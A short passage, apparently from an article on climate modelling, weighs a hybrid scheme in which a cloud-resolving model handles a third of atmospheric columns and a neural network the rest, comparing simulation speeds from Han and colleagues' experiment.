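A better fallback might be the cloud-resolving model that the network learned from. At the speeds in Han and colleagues' experiment, a model that used it for a third of the columns and the network for the rest would simulate about 1.2 years per day, compared with 0.49 for the full multi-scale model and 5.2 for the hybrid. This estimate assumes the computer can divide the work evenly. Each cloud-resolving model would also need time to develop realistic clouds after being switched on. Data from the columns it handled could be used to train the next version of the network.
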